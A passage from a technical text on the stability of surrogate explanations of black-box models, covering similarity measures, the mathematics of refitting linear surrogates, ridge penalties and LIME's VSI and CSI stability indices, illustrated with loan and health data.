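- **Rank correlation** (Spearman's) is $1 - \dfrac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$, where $r_i$ is the change in feature $i$'s rank and $n$ the number of features. It ignores how far apart the weights are, and also their signs if the analyst ranks features by the size of their weights.
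- **Top-$k$ overlap** is $|T_k \cap T'_k|/k$, where $T_k$ and $T'_k$ are the sets of the $k$ features with the largest weights. It ignores order, sign and everything below the cut.
- **Sign agreement** is the number of features that are in both top-$k$ sets with the same sign, divided by $k$. It ignores order and size.

The table applies them to three possible refits of the surrogate with weights (0.5, 2.0, −1.0). It assumes normally distributed, standardised features, a correlation of 0.99 between income and credit score, debts independent of both, and intercepts of zero.

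| | All weights doubled | Income and credit score weights exchanged | Sign of debts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | (1.0, 4.0, −2.0) | (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) | (0.5, 2.0, 1.0) |
| Coefficient mismatch | 2.29 | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Rank correlation, by size | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Top-2 sign agreement | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
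| Decisions that change | 0% | 2.5% | 24% |

The mismatches are nearly equal, although the refits change between none and a quarter of the decisions. Rank correlation is lowest for the exchange, which hardly affects decisions, and highest for the reversed sign, which affects them most.

Rank correlation can also fall sharply when two nearly equal weights swap order. If three weights change from (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) to (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), the mismatch is only 0.014, but the rank correlation falls to 0.5. A much larger change, from (10, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), leaves it at 1 because the order stays the same.

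Top-$k$ overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap chance would produce. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* compared the top five of seven features on a set of criminal-justice records. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so the overlap can't be below 60%, and random choices would average 71%. With five features out of twenty, random choices would average 25%. The high chance level may partly explain why top-feature overlap on the criminal-justice records was higher than most of the stricter measures.

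An analyst can combine several measures. For LIME, the VSI index compares the selected features, and the CSI index compares their coefficients. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) used Euclidean distance alongside top-feature and sign disagreement because earlier comparisons of attribution methods had omitted it.

### Structure and function

All of these measures except the last row of the table are structural, meaning that they compare the contents of two surrogates. A functional measure compares their outputs. For surrogates that classify, the simplest is the disagreement rate

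$$\Pr_{x \sim q}\bigl[\hat{E}(x) \neq \hat{E}'(x)\bigr],$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the inputs. Turney's measure of stability from 1995 was also functional.

For linear classifiers without intercepts and normally distributed features centred on zero, the disagreement rate has an exact formula:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w'}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\,\sqrt{w'^\top \Sigma\, w'}}\right).$$

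If the features are uncorrelated and standardised, the fraction inside the brackets is the cosine similarity, so a cosine of 0.9 means that 14% of decisions differ. In the table, swapping the weights of income and credit score changes 2.5% of decisions on the bank's correlated data, but would change 31% if the features were independent. For linear surrogates, a structural comparison is therefore much like a functional comparison on uncorrelated data.

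The disagreement rate between two surrogates often adds little information beyond their fidelity when it is measured on the data used to fit them. If each surrogate disagrees with the black box on 5% of those inputs, they can disagree with each other on at most 10%. Two high-fidelity surrogates must therefore be functionally similar on that data, and detecting that their explanations differ requires a structural measure or different data. The limit is looser when fidelity is low. Two surrogates that each match the network on 61% of inputs, as ROPE's single logistic regression did on the bail data, could disagree with each other on up to 78%.

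A structural difference without a functional one usually means that the features are redundant, and inputs on which they are no longer redundant can show which surrogate matches the black box. A functional difference is more serious in one respect, because when two surrogates give different yes-or-no answers for the same input, exactly one of them fails to match the black box.

Outputs can also change a lot when the weights hardly do. If ten standardised features have pairwise correlations of 0.99 and every weight rises by 0.1, the mismatch is 0.32, but the outputs change by about 1.0 because the ten small changes add up. Many applicants near the threshold would then get a different decision, though a reader comparing the two lists of weights might see little reason for concern.

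### Similarity measures for text explanations

The choice of measure can decide whether an explanation method looks stable. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, tested this on LIME explanations of a text classifier, which rank the words of a document by weight. Their attack replaced words one at a time with close substitutes, keeping the classifier's predicted label the same, until the new explanation's similarity to the original fell below a threshold. This changes the input as well as LIME's random samples, so it doesn't test refitting alone, but each explanation comes from a newly fitted surrogate and the problem of comparing them is the same.

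They compared nine measures. The Jaccard index divides the number of words that two explanations share by the number that appear in either. Spearman's footrule adds up how far each word moves in the ranking. A third measure, which they call Kendall's tau, came in the same two versions as the others, one plain and one that counts a word more if it had a large weight in the original explanation. The remaining three were versions of rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares the top word, then the top two words, then the top three, and so on:

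$$\text{RBO} = \frac{|A_m \cap B_m|}{m}\,p^m + (1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{m} p^{\,i-1}\,\frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{i}.$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the top $i$ words of each explanation, and $m$ is the length of the lists. A smaller $p$ gives more weight to the top words. If the two most important words swap places and nothing else changes, the similarity falls from 1 to exactly $p$, which is 0.5 in one version and 0.9 in another.

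One pair of explanations in the paper shows how far the measures can differ. A patient writes about heartburn, and the attack changes "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" remains by far the most important word, while several less important words change rank or drop out. The similarity of the two explanations is 0.90 by weighted Jaccard, 0.72 by plain Jaccard, 0.50 by Spearman and 0.10 by Kendall.

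The full experiment used 50 attacks for each combination of measure and threshold, on short tweets and on patients' descriptions of symptoms. The table gives the share of attacks that brought similarity below 50%. The last two columns come from a follow-up that gave credit for synonyms.

| Measure | Tweets | Symptoms | Tweets, with synonyms | Symptoms, with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 100% | 100% | 86% | 96% |
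| Jaccard | 88% | 98% | 0% | 8% |
| Spearman | 83% | 92% | 2% | 0% |
| Kendall, weighted | 74% | 72% | – | – |
| Spearman, weighted | 43% | 60% | – | – |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 40% | 24% | 40% | 24% |
| RBO, $p = 0.7$ | 29% | 20% | 14% | 12% |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 7% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Jaccard, weighted | 0% | 2% | – | – |

On the symptoms data, LIME looks almost completely unstable by plain Jaccard and almost completely stable by weighted Jaccard. Some of this gap is because a similarity of 50% doesn't represent the same amount of change in every measure. The attacks for each measure were also guided by that measure, so the rows differ in their substitutions as well as their scoring.

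The result for Kendall is weak evidence about the usual measure of that name. Kendall's tau normally counts the pairs of items whose order has reversed, but the paper's formula counts the positions that hold a different word. If the last of five words moves to the top, all five positions change and the paper's formula gives a similarity of 0. Only four of the ten pairs have reversed, so the usual measure would give a similarity of 0.6.

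Burger and colleagues attribute Kendall's near-perfect success rate mainly to LIME's random variation and only slightly to the changed words. They also note that thresholds near 70% approach that variation on some data sets. An analyst should therefore run LIME several times on the unchanged text and see how similar the results are before setting a threshold. Burger and colleagues favour RBO as a compromise between measures that react to any change and measures that react only when the top word disappears.

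Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, address a more basic problem, which is that Jaccard ignores how similar two words are. If an attack changes "worried" to "alarmed" and the new explanation lists "alarmed" in the same place, Jaccard counts the word as lost, although a reader would barely notice the difference. They instead pair each replaced word with its substitute and give partial credit, from 0 to 1, for how similar the two are. They estimate this similarity from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how people use each word.

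Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives an example in which all three words of an explanation are replaced, and the new words have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the originals. Plain Jaccard similarity is 0. If similar words get partial credit, the analyst has to choose between dividing the total by the six distinct words, which gives $1.8/6 = 0.3$, and counting each pair as one word, which gives $1.8/3 = 0.6$.

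The drop in the table from 98% to 8% for Jaccard may overstate how robust LIME is, because word vectors tend to give some credit even to unrelated words. When Burger instead used a thesaurus, which gives full credit to listed synonyms and none to other words, the average success rate for Jaccard on tweets was 34%, compared with 1% for word vectors and 54% without any credit. He concludes that the source of the similarity scores isn't particularly important, which is hard to reconcile with such a large difference. For Spearman, the formula counts a substitute that keeps the original word's rank as no change, even if the two words differ in meaning.

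Burger also applied synonym credit only to the finished results, not during the attacks, because repeating the search would have taken over a month of computing. An attacker who aimed to lower the synonym-weighted measure directly might find substitutions that these attacks missed. The synonym-weighted rates are therefore best read as showing that the plain measures exaggerated the effect of these particular attacks.

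Correlated features in loan data raise a similar issue, and the matrix $\Sigma$ in the formula for output differences serves the same purpose as the synonym scores. But while most readers can treat "worried" and "alarmed" as interchangeable, a loan applicant can't treat income and credit score that way, because they have to decide which one to improve.

### Measures by type of explanation

Dembinsky and colleagues published their review in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026. They searched three databases, followed up citations, read 866 papers in full and kept the 362 that proposed a measure or a variant of one. They sorted these measures into 41 groups. Twenty-five apply to feature attributions, but only 11 have a documented use with surrogates that are themselves the explanation. The reviewers judge that another ten could be adapted for such surrogates.

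The review puts the 2020 paper's fidelity and stability tests in separate groups, which match the distinction between function and structure. The 2020 paper is the only reference in the fidelity test's group, "Prediction Neighborhood Continuity". The stability test's group, "Neighborhood Continuity", has 19, mostly about feature attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues call the idea behind this group "broadly transferable" to other types of explanation and give the stability test as their example.

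The similarity measures they list depend on the type of explanation. They use CE for concept explanations, which describe a model in terms of higher-level properties such as stripes in an image. They put counterfactual explanations, which other authors often shorten to CE, under ExE.

| Abbreviation | Type of explanation | Ways to compare two explanations |
|---|---|---|
| FA | feature attributions | vector distances, cosine, rank correlation, top-$k$ overlap |
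| WBS | white-box surrogates | coefficient mismatch for linear models; shared rules, features or nodes for rules and trees |
| CE | concept explanations | the same measures as for feature attributions |
| ExE | example explanations, including counterfactuals | depends on the model and the kind of data |
| NLE | natural language explanations | scores for overlapping text, such as BLEU and ROUGE |

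The review also describes the common practice of rescaling each list of attributions to run from 0 to 1. This is risky for surrogates because it turns the weights (0.5, 2.0, −1.0) into (0.5, 1.0, 0.0), so debts, which counted strongly against the applicant, seem to have no influence. Dividing the weights by the length of the vector instead keeps their signs.

Few of the measures in the review have a threshold for a good score, and Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing results with a naive or random baseline. For a refitting test, one baseline is the mismatch after randomly shuffling the surrogate's weights among the features. A refit that is no closer to the original than a random shuffle has preserved very little of the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that a measure is less informative as a test when a method optimises it while building the explanation. *Reckoning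 with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), for instance, makes agreement between explanations a goal of training.

### Averages and worst cases

A test of local surrogates produces one difference for each applicant. Averaging is the most natural way to combine these differences, but it can hide large changes for a few applicants. Suppose refitting changes the explanations of 95 applicants by 0.1 each and those of the other five by 4.0 each. The average is about 0.3, the same as if everyone's explanation had changed by 0.3, even though five people received entirely different reasons. The weighted coefficient mismatch for several local models has the same weakness.

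The usual alternative is to report the worst case, meaning the lowest similarity or largest distance found for any input. This suits a bank that owes every rejected applicant a dependable reason. But the worst case can only get worse as the analyst tests more applicants, so figures from samples of different sizes aren't comparable, and a single odd record can determine the result. A high percentile, such as the change that 95% of applicants stay below, reduces both problems.

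A global surrogate gives only one difference per refit, so the analyst has to refit repeatedly to estimate the spread. Twenty refits on separately perturbed data give 190 pairs to compare, but even the largest difference among them reflects only the random noise that was drawn. Burger and colleagues instead searched for damaging changes, which can find rare failures that random noise would almost never produce. The search's success rate is evidence of what an adversary could do to an explanation, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary variation in the data would change one.

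## Mathematical results on why a refitted surrogate changes

When an analyst refits a linear surrogate on perturbed data, its weights can change because each fit uses a finite sample, and different samples give slightly different weights. The perturbation can also change which linear model best fits the black box. More data reduces the sampling noise but not the change in the best fit, so a difference in weights is hard to interpret until the analyst knows how much of it comes from each.

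### Least squares and ridge regression

Let $X$ be a table of inputs, with one row per application and one column per feature, and let $f(X)$ be the list of the black box's outputs for them. To keep the formulas short, suppose that the features and outputs all average zero, so the surrogate needs no intercept. Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between the two models' outputs:

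$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top f(X).$$

Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, which gives

$$\hat{w}_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top f(X).$$

In ordinary regression, the outcome includes random errors. For example, two applicants may have identical finances, but only one of them repays. A deterministic black box always gives the same output for the same input, so the data used to fit its surrogate contain no such errors. Suppose the black box is itself linear with weights $a$, so that $f(X) = Xa$. If the sample is reasonably large and no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, the least-squares formula reduces to $\hat{w} = a$, and the mismatch is zero however much noise the analyst adds to the inputs.

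A ridge penalty can create a mismatch where least squares would have none. With one feature whose squared values add up to $S$, the ridge weight is $a\,S/(S+\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ equals $S$, the weight is $0.5a$ instead of $a$, and noise that raises $S$ by 20% increases it to about $0.545a$.

### Curved black boxes

As the sample grows, the least-squares weights approach the best linear approximation to the black box on the input distribution $P$, which is $w(P) = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]$. If $P'$ is the distribution after the perturbation and $\hat{w}'$ the refitted weights, the difference between the two surrogates is

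$$\hat{w}' - \hat{w} = \underbrace{w(P') - w(P)}_{\text{change in the best approximation}} + \underbrace{(\hat{w}' - w(P')) - (\hat{w} - w(P))}_{\text{sampling noise}}.$$

*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that the best linear approximation to a function depends on the input distribution if and only if the function is nonlinear. The paper is about ordinary regression, where two studies of the same relationship can report different slopes only because their subjects covered different ranges.

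If a black box has one input $x$, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and outputs $f(x) = x^3$, the best slope for a linear surrogate is $\mathbb{E}[x^4]/\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 3$. If we add noise of variance 0.2 to the inputs, as in the 2020 stability test, and query the same black box at the new points, the input variance becomes 1.2. The best slope for a normal input with mean 0 and variance $s^2$ is $3s^4/s^2 = 3s^2$, so it rises to 3.6. These are the slopes for unlimited data, so there is no sampling error. The increase of 0.6 comes entirely from the curvature of $f$ and the wider spread of the inputs.

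The analyst has to query the black box again after adding the noise. If she pairs the old outputs with the noisy inputs, the slope falls to $3/1.2 = 2.5$ instead of rising to 3.6. The same mistake would shrink the slope for a linear black box by a sixth, although correct refitting would leave it unchanged.

Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a narrow range, so refitting changes a local surrogate little if the noise is small compared with the neighbourhood the surrogate is meant to describe. Suppose the inputs cluster around $x = 1$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best slope is 3.03, and noise that widens the variance by 20% raises it only to 3.036. But noise with the original variance of 0.2 would raise it to 3.63, again a mismatch of 0.6.

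Spreading the data more widely can also lower a surrogate's slope. Suppose a bank's approval probability is a logistic function with a weight of 2 on one standardised feature. The best-fitting straight line through the probabilities has a slope of 0.303 on the original data and 0.286 on the noisy data, because more of the noisy points lie where the probability is already close to 0 or 1. A logistic regression surrogate would have a weight of 2 in both cases.

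If Lakkaraju and colleagues used LIME's usual straight-line fit in the 2020 stability test, part of LIME's mismatch could come from approximating a curve with a straight line, which ROPE's logistic surrogates didn't have to do. With random labels, though, the probabilities would be almost linear, and this effect would nearly vanish.

*Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a model as misspecified when its fitted parameters depend on where the inputs fall. By this definition, a mismatch that persists with unlimited data means that the black box lies outside the surrogate's family, even if the fitting program worked perfectly. Whether that counts against the explanation depends on how people use it. A slope of 3.6 correctly summarizes the cubic on the wider data, but it will mislead a reader who treats it as a fixed property of the black box.

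The absence of a mismatch doesn't show that the black box is linear. If $f(x) = x^2$ and the inputs are symmetric around zero, the best-fitting slope is zero before and after the noise is added, so the surrogate is stable but explains none of the variation in the output.

### The unperturbed baseline

Sampling noise remains even though the black box's outputs contain no random error. Buja and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of five points taken from the same smooth curve. The lines fitted to the two sets differ because the points fall on different parts of the curve. If the points came from a straight line, both sets would give the same fitted line.

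They also give the size of the effect. Let $\eta(x) = f(x) - w(P)^\top x$ be the part of the black box that the best linear approximation misses, and let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. For a large sample of $n$ points from a deterministic black box,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{w}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(x)^2\, x x^\top\bigr]\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

For the cubic, this is $42/n$ on the original data and about $60/n$ on the noisy data. The table gives the typical (root mean square) difference between two slopes fitted to separate fresh samples.

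| Points per sample | Both samples unperturbed | One sample perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| 50,000 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

With 500 points, two surrogates fitted to clean data already differ by 0.41, so the noise accounts for only part of the 0.75. A refitting test therefore needs a baseline in which the surrogate is fitted twice to fresh samples from the unperturbed data. The effects of sampling and noise add as squares, so the estimated effect of the noise is $\sqrt{0.75^2 - 0.41^2} \approx 0.63$, which is close to the true 0.6, whereas subtracting directly would give 0.34.

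Correlated features increase the sampling noise through $\Sigma^{-1}$. Suppose that income and credit score have a correlation of 0.99 and that the surrogate's errors come from an unrelated feature with a curved effect. The typical mismatch in the income and credit score weights is then about seven times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. Sampling noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it is the likely cause if ten times as much data cuts the mismatch by a factor of about three.

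The 2020 test, whose description mentions no baseline, added noise to the same 5,000 points instead of drawing new ones, so the two fits share some of their sampling error. In the cubic example, reusing the points reduces the sampling noise in the mismatch from about 0.14 to 0.07. A baseline with fresh samples would therefore overstate the role of chance in such a test. The analyst should either draw fresh points for the perturbed data too or account for the shared points.

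### Stability without fidelity

A heavy enough ridge penalty makes any surrogate look stable, because it shrinks every weight towards zero on both data sets. The next table shows results for the cubic with unlimited data as the penalty increases. The penalty is given per data point ($\lambda/n$), and $R^2$ measures fidelity on the original data.

| Penalty | Slope, original data | Slope, noisy data | Mismatch | Mismatch relative to original slope | $R^2$ |
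|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.60 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.96 | 0.46 | 31% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 41% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.013 | 44% | 0.01 |

The last surrogate is about 46 times as stable as the first by coefficient mismatch alone, but it explains only 1% of the variation in the black box's output. Dividing the mismatch by the length of the original weight vector reverses the ranking, because the relative change more than doubles as the penalty grows. A relative measure still can't detect every worthless surrogate, since a program that ignores the black box and always returns the weights (0.5, 2.0, −1.0) has no mismatch on either scale.

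Reports of stability should therefore also give fidelity and state the data it was measured on. A fair comparison between two explanation methods would tune them to the same fidelity and then compare their mismatch, or plot mismatch against fidelity over a range of penalties. In *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026) study the same trade-off for statistical estimators in general. They treat stability as a constraint and ask how much accuracy is still possible in the worst case.

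### What LIME's coefficients converge to

The result for linear black boxes doesn't carry over to LIME's default setup for tabular data, because even a linear black box is not linear in the features LIME uses to fit its surrogate. LIME divides each original feature into four bins with equal shares of the data, and the surrogate's inputs record only whether a variant falls in the same bin as the applicant. A coefficient then describes the effect of, say, having an income in the top quarter.

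Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gave the first theoretical analysis of LIME. They assumed a linear black box, normally distributed samples with the same variance for every feature, and no ridge penalty. Under these conditions, LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of perturbed samples. Each coefficient is proportional to the black box's weight for that feature, so features the black box ignores get coefficients near zero.

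However, the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the neighbourhood width the analyst chooses. In one experiment the black box was $10x_1 - 10x_2$, and eight other features had no effect. The theory gives coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 for the two active features, and 20 runs with 10,000 samples each matched these values. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature's coefficient dropped to zero, although its true weight was as large in magnitude as the first's. An analyst who only repeated LIME at that width would get consistent explanations that all left out an important feature.

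That analysis weighted samples by their distance from the applicant, while LIME's software weights them by how many features fall in a different box from the applicant's. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) covers the software's default weights and any black box with bounded outputs, again without a penalty. Leaving out the penalty makes little difference in practice, because the software's default of $\lambda = 1$ is tiny compared with its 5,000 samples. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the coefficients visibly shrink towards zero.

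The main theorem again proves that the coefficients converge, and it gives a sample size that guarantees a chosen precision. For ten features, outputs between −1 and 1 and the default settings, the guaranteed sample size is more than $10^{20}$ for a 95% chance of coming within 0.1 of the limit. In the experiments, the coefficients match the limit well with 5,000 samples, so the bound is far too loose to predict how much two runs will differ.

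Changes to the black box can also move the surrogate's limiting coefficients. With ten features and default settings, they move by at most about 14 times the largest change in the black box's output. If retraining changes no output by more than 0.01, the coefficients move by at most about 0.14. Other bounds apply directly to retrained networks.

Changes in the data can have a larger effect because they move the boundaries of the boxes. For a linear black box, the limiting coefficient equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's average inside the applicant's box and its average outside. Suppose the weight is 1, incomes follow a standard normal distribution, and an applicant's income is 0.70. She is just inside the top quarter, which starts at 0.67, so her income coefficient is about 1.69. After the analyst adds noise of variance 0.2 and recomputes the boxes, the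 top quarter starts at 0.74. The applicant drops into the third quarter and her coefficient falls to about 0.47, even though the black box is linear and the sample is unlimited.

### Bounds for global feature effects

Explanations that don't fit a surrogate can still depend on the data. A partial dependence plot shows the black box's average output when one feature is fixed at a given value and the others vary as they do in the data. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a black box that outputs 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. For any positive $x_1$, the plot's value is the share of the data in which $x_2$ is positive. If that share rises from 50% to 90%, the plot's value rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

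They prove that if the black box's outputs never exceed $B$ in size, then

$$\bigl|\mathrm{PD}(x_s; P) - \mathrm{PD}(x_s; P')\bigr| \leq 2B \cdot d_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

where $\mathrm{PD}(x_s; P)$ is the partial dependence at the value $x_s$, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. For a black box that outputs probabilities, subtracting 0.5 from every output halves $B$, so the change is at most $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ itself. If there are ten other features, all independent with variance 1, noise of variance 0.2 gives a distance of about 0.16. The average predicted probability can then change by at most 16 percentage points.

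A few extreme inputs can greatly change least-squares weights, although they have little influence on an average of bounded outputs. For example, suppose a black box has a single normally distributed input and outputs 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative. Moving a random 1% of the inputs to 10 or −10 (equally often) changes the distribution by a distance of only 0.01, but reduces the least-squares slope from 0.40 to 0.22.

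Baniecki and colleagues derive a similar bound for accumulated local effects, which add up the black box's average slope over successive values of a feature. The bound holds only if there is a limit on how steep the black box can be, which rules out decision trees and other models whose outputs jump. If the black box changes but the data don't, a partial dependence plot moves by no more than the largest change in the black box's output. The corresponding bound for accumulated local effects uses the largest change in the black box's slope.

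In experiments on neural networks from the *OpenXAI* benchmark, Baniecki and colleagues compared random noise with perturbations chosen by a search program to change the explanation as much as possible. The search could usually change the explanation drastically on the diabetes data, but this was much harder on a synthetic data set. They also added noise to the networks' weights, one layer after another. Accumulated local effects changed much less than partial dependence, which they count as a failure because an explanation ought to change when its model has changed drastically.

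### Averaging many surrogates

Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, define stability in a way that fits the refitting test closely. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a procedure that turns a data set into an output, and let $P$ now describe random pairs $(Z, Z')$ of an original data set and its perturbed version. The stability parameter is

$$\beta_P^2(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z') \sim P}\bigl[\,\|\mathcal{A}(Z) - \mathcal{A}(Z')\|^2\,\bigr].$$

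If $\mathcal{A}$ queries a fixed black box and returns the surrogate's weights, then $\beta_P$ is the root mean square coefficient mismatch. Depending on the choice of $P$, the test can delete a point, corrupt or hide some of the values, or add noise to all of them.

Barber and Samworth then ask how much stability a procedure gains by averaging its outputs over many altered copies of the data. Their bound depends on the perturbation and the averaging method, but not on the procedure itself, provided that its outputs are bounded. For bagging, which averages over random subsets, let $p$ be the probability that a subset contains a given point. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average squared change from deleting one of $n$ points is at most

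$$\frac{1}{4(n-1)} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With 5,000 data points and subsets of half the data, the typical change is at most 0.007. A version for vectors applies to surrogate weights. If the weights always lie within distance 5 of some fixed point, the typical mismatch after deleting one data point is below 0.1.

The guarantee is much weaker for the kind of noise used in the 2020 test. Barber and Samworth also consider averaging over copies of the data with added normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, when $s$ of the $n$ values have been corrupted and no value exceeds $B$ in size. The bound is then

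$$\frac{s\,\bigl(e^{4B^2 s/\sigma^2} - 1\bigr)}{4n}.$$

The bound is useful when $s$ is small, but the 2020 test altered every value. The largest possible squared change is 1, and with $s = n = 5{,}000$ the bound falls below that only if the averaging noise has a standard deviation more than 110 times $B$, which would obscure the data.

The cubic shows why averaging can't remove every mismatch. Suppose the analyst averages surrogates over copies of the data with extra noise of variance 1, querying the black box each time. With unlimited data, the slope is $3 \times 2 = 6$ for the original data and $3 \times 2.2 = 6.6$ for the perturbed data, so the mismatch is still 0.6. Averaging over random subsets leaves the slopes at 3 and 3.6. Both methods reduce variation due to sampling, but neither changes the black box's curvature, which causes the remaining mismatch.

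Averaging can also make an explanation harder to read. The average of several linear surrogates is still linear, but if each surrogate selects a different five of twenty features, the average may give weight to all twenty. Averaging trees has the same drawback. A single tree can also change abruptly when two candidate splits are nearly tied, which requires a separate statistical test.

Barber and Samworth cite earlier proofs that no experiment can certify the stability of an arbitrary algorithm from limited data. This limit is less severe for surrogates than for most statistical models because the analyst can always generate more pseudo-data.

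## Experiments that refit a linear surrogate while the model stays fixed

The simplest refitting experiments run LIME repeatedly on the same input, changing only the random variants of that input that LIME generates. All the variants come from one distribution, so the best linear approximation stays the same and any change in the explanation is sampling noise. The 2020 stability test was broader because it added noise to the data, which also changed the distribution.

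With enough variants, the coefficients from two runs will match as closely as the analyst likes, but they can both be wrong. For example, Garreau and von Luxburg found that an important feature can get a coefficient of zero. The test also cannot show whether an explanation would stay the same after retraining, because the network never changes.

### Measuring agreement between runs

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two indices for comparing repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether LIME selects the same features each time, and the Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether it gives them similar coefficients.

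1. The analyst runs LIME several times on the same input, keeping the same number of features in each run.
2. For every pair of runs, she divides the number of shared features by the number kept. The average is the VSI.
3. For each feature, she collects a 95% confidence interval for its coefficient from every run that selected it, and calculates the share of pairs of intervals that overlap.
4. The average of these shares over the features is the CSI.

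Suppose she runs LIME three times on a loan application and keeps two features each time, with these confidence intervals:

| Run | Credit score | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.19 | – |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.24 | – |
| 3 | 0.37 to 0.47 | – | −0.18 to −0.10 |

Runs 1 and 2 share both features, and each shares one of its two features with run 3. The VSI is therefore (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 67%. For credit score, two of the three pairs of intervals overlap, and for income the only pair does, so the CSI is (0.67 + 1)/2, or 83%. Debts appeared only once, so it has no pair to compare and the published algorithm would divide by zero. The analyst therefore has to leave debts out, although LIME selected it the least consistently.

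Visani and colleagues tested the indices on 56,311 loans from several Italian financial institutions, about 3% of them to bad payers. The black box was a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, with 20 features. They ran LIME 10 times per setting and kept seven features in each explanation. For one customer whom the model correctly classed as a good payer, a suitable kernel width and ridge penalty gave high values on both indices, while poorly chosen values gave a different explanation in each run. Choosing seven of the 20 features at random would give an average VSI of 35%, so 35% is a better baseline than zero.

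In the stable explanation, the most important features were the customer's credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments. Visani and colleagues note that this makes financial sense, but that doesn't show the model relied on these features. They acknowledge in their conclusion that LIME's explanations can be consistent and still be far from the model.

A high CSI is also weaker evidence than it seems. Two accurate 95% confidence intervals for the same quantity overlap about 99.4% of the time, whether they are wide or narrow. With few samples the coefficients vary a lot, but the intervals are wide too, so the CSI stays high. It falls mainly when the intervals are too narrow for the coefficients' actual variation. The published formula makes them too narrow when the neighbourhood is small, because it divides the weighted squared errors by the total number of variants,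 including those with almost no weight. If the kernel gives full weight to 200 of 5,000 variants and none to the rest, the intervals are five times too narrow, and only about 42% of pairs overlap.

### Choosing the kernel width

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, studied how kernel width affects stability and fit, using a fifth-degree polynomial with one input as a toy black box. As they widened the kernel, the CSI rose and $R^2$ fell, with some random scatter in both.

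OptiLIME has the analyst choose a target for $R^2$ and then looks for the widest neighbourhood that still reaches it. For a kernel width $k$ and a target $\tilde{R}^2$, the search maximises

$$l(k) = \begin{cases} R^2(k) & \text{if } R^2(k) \leq \tilde{R}^2,\\ 2\tilde{R}^2 - R^2(k) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The score peaks where $R^2$ equals the target. A narrower neighbourhood would fit better than the analyst requires, at a cost in stability.

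Visani and colleagues applied the method to NHANES I, an American health survey, with 14,407 people and 79 features. The black box was a gradient boosting model that predicted the risk of death over 20 years. They set a target of 0.9 and explained the predictions for two people. An extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. The younger person's explanation needed a smaller neighbourhood to reach the target, and its VSI and CSI were lower. Each search took just over two minutes on a laptop.

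The toy example overstates the conflict between stability and fit, because the CSI can fall even when the surrogate's slope becomes more stable. For a black box that curves like a parabola near the input, with inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, shrinking the neighbourhood's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.02 lowers the expected CSI from about 88% to about 52%. Yet the slope varies less than half as much between runs, because the curve is straighter over the shorter range. With three or more features the conflict is real, because the number of nearby variants falls so quickly that the slopes do vary more.

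LIME's ridge penalty is normally negligible, but it also becomes harmful when the neighbourhood is narrow. Almost all the variants then have weights close to zero, so the penalty dominates and shrinks the coefficients. Visani and colleagues therefore recommend removing the penalty.

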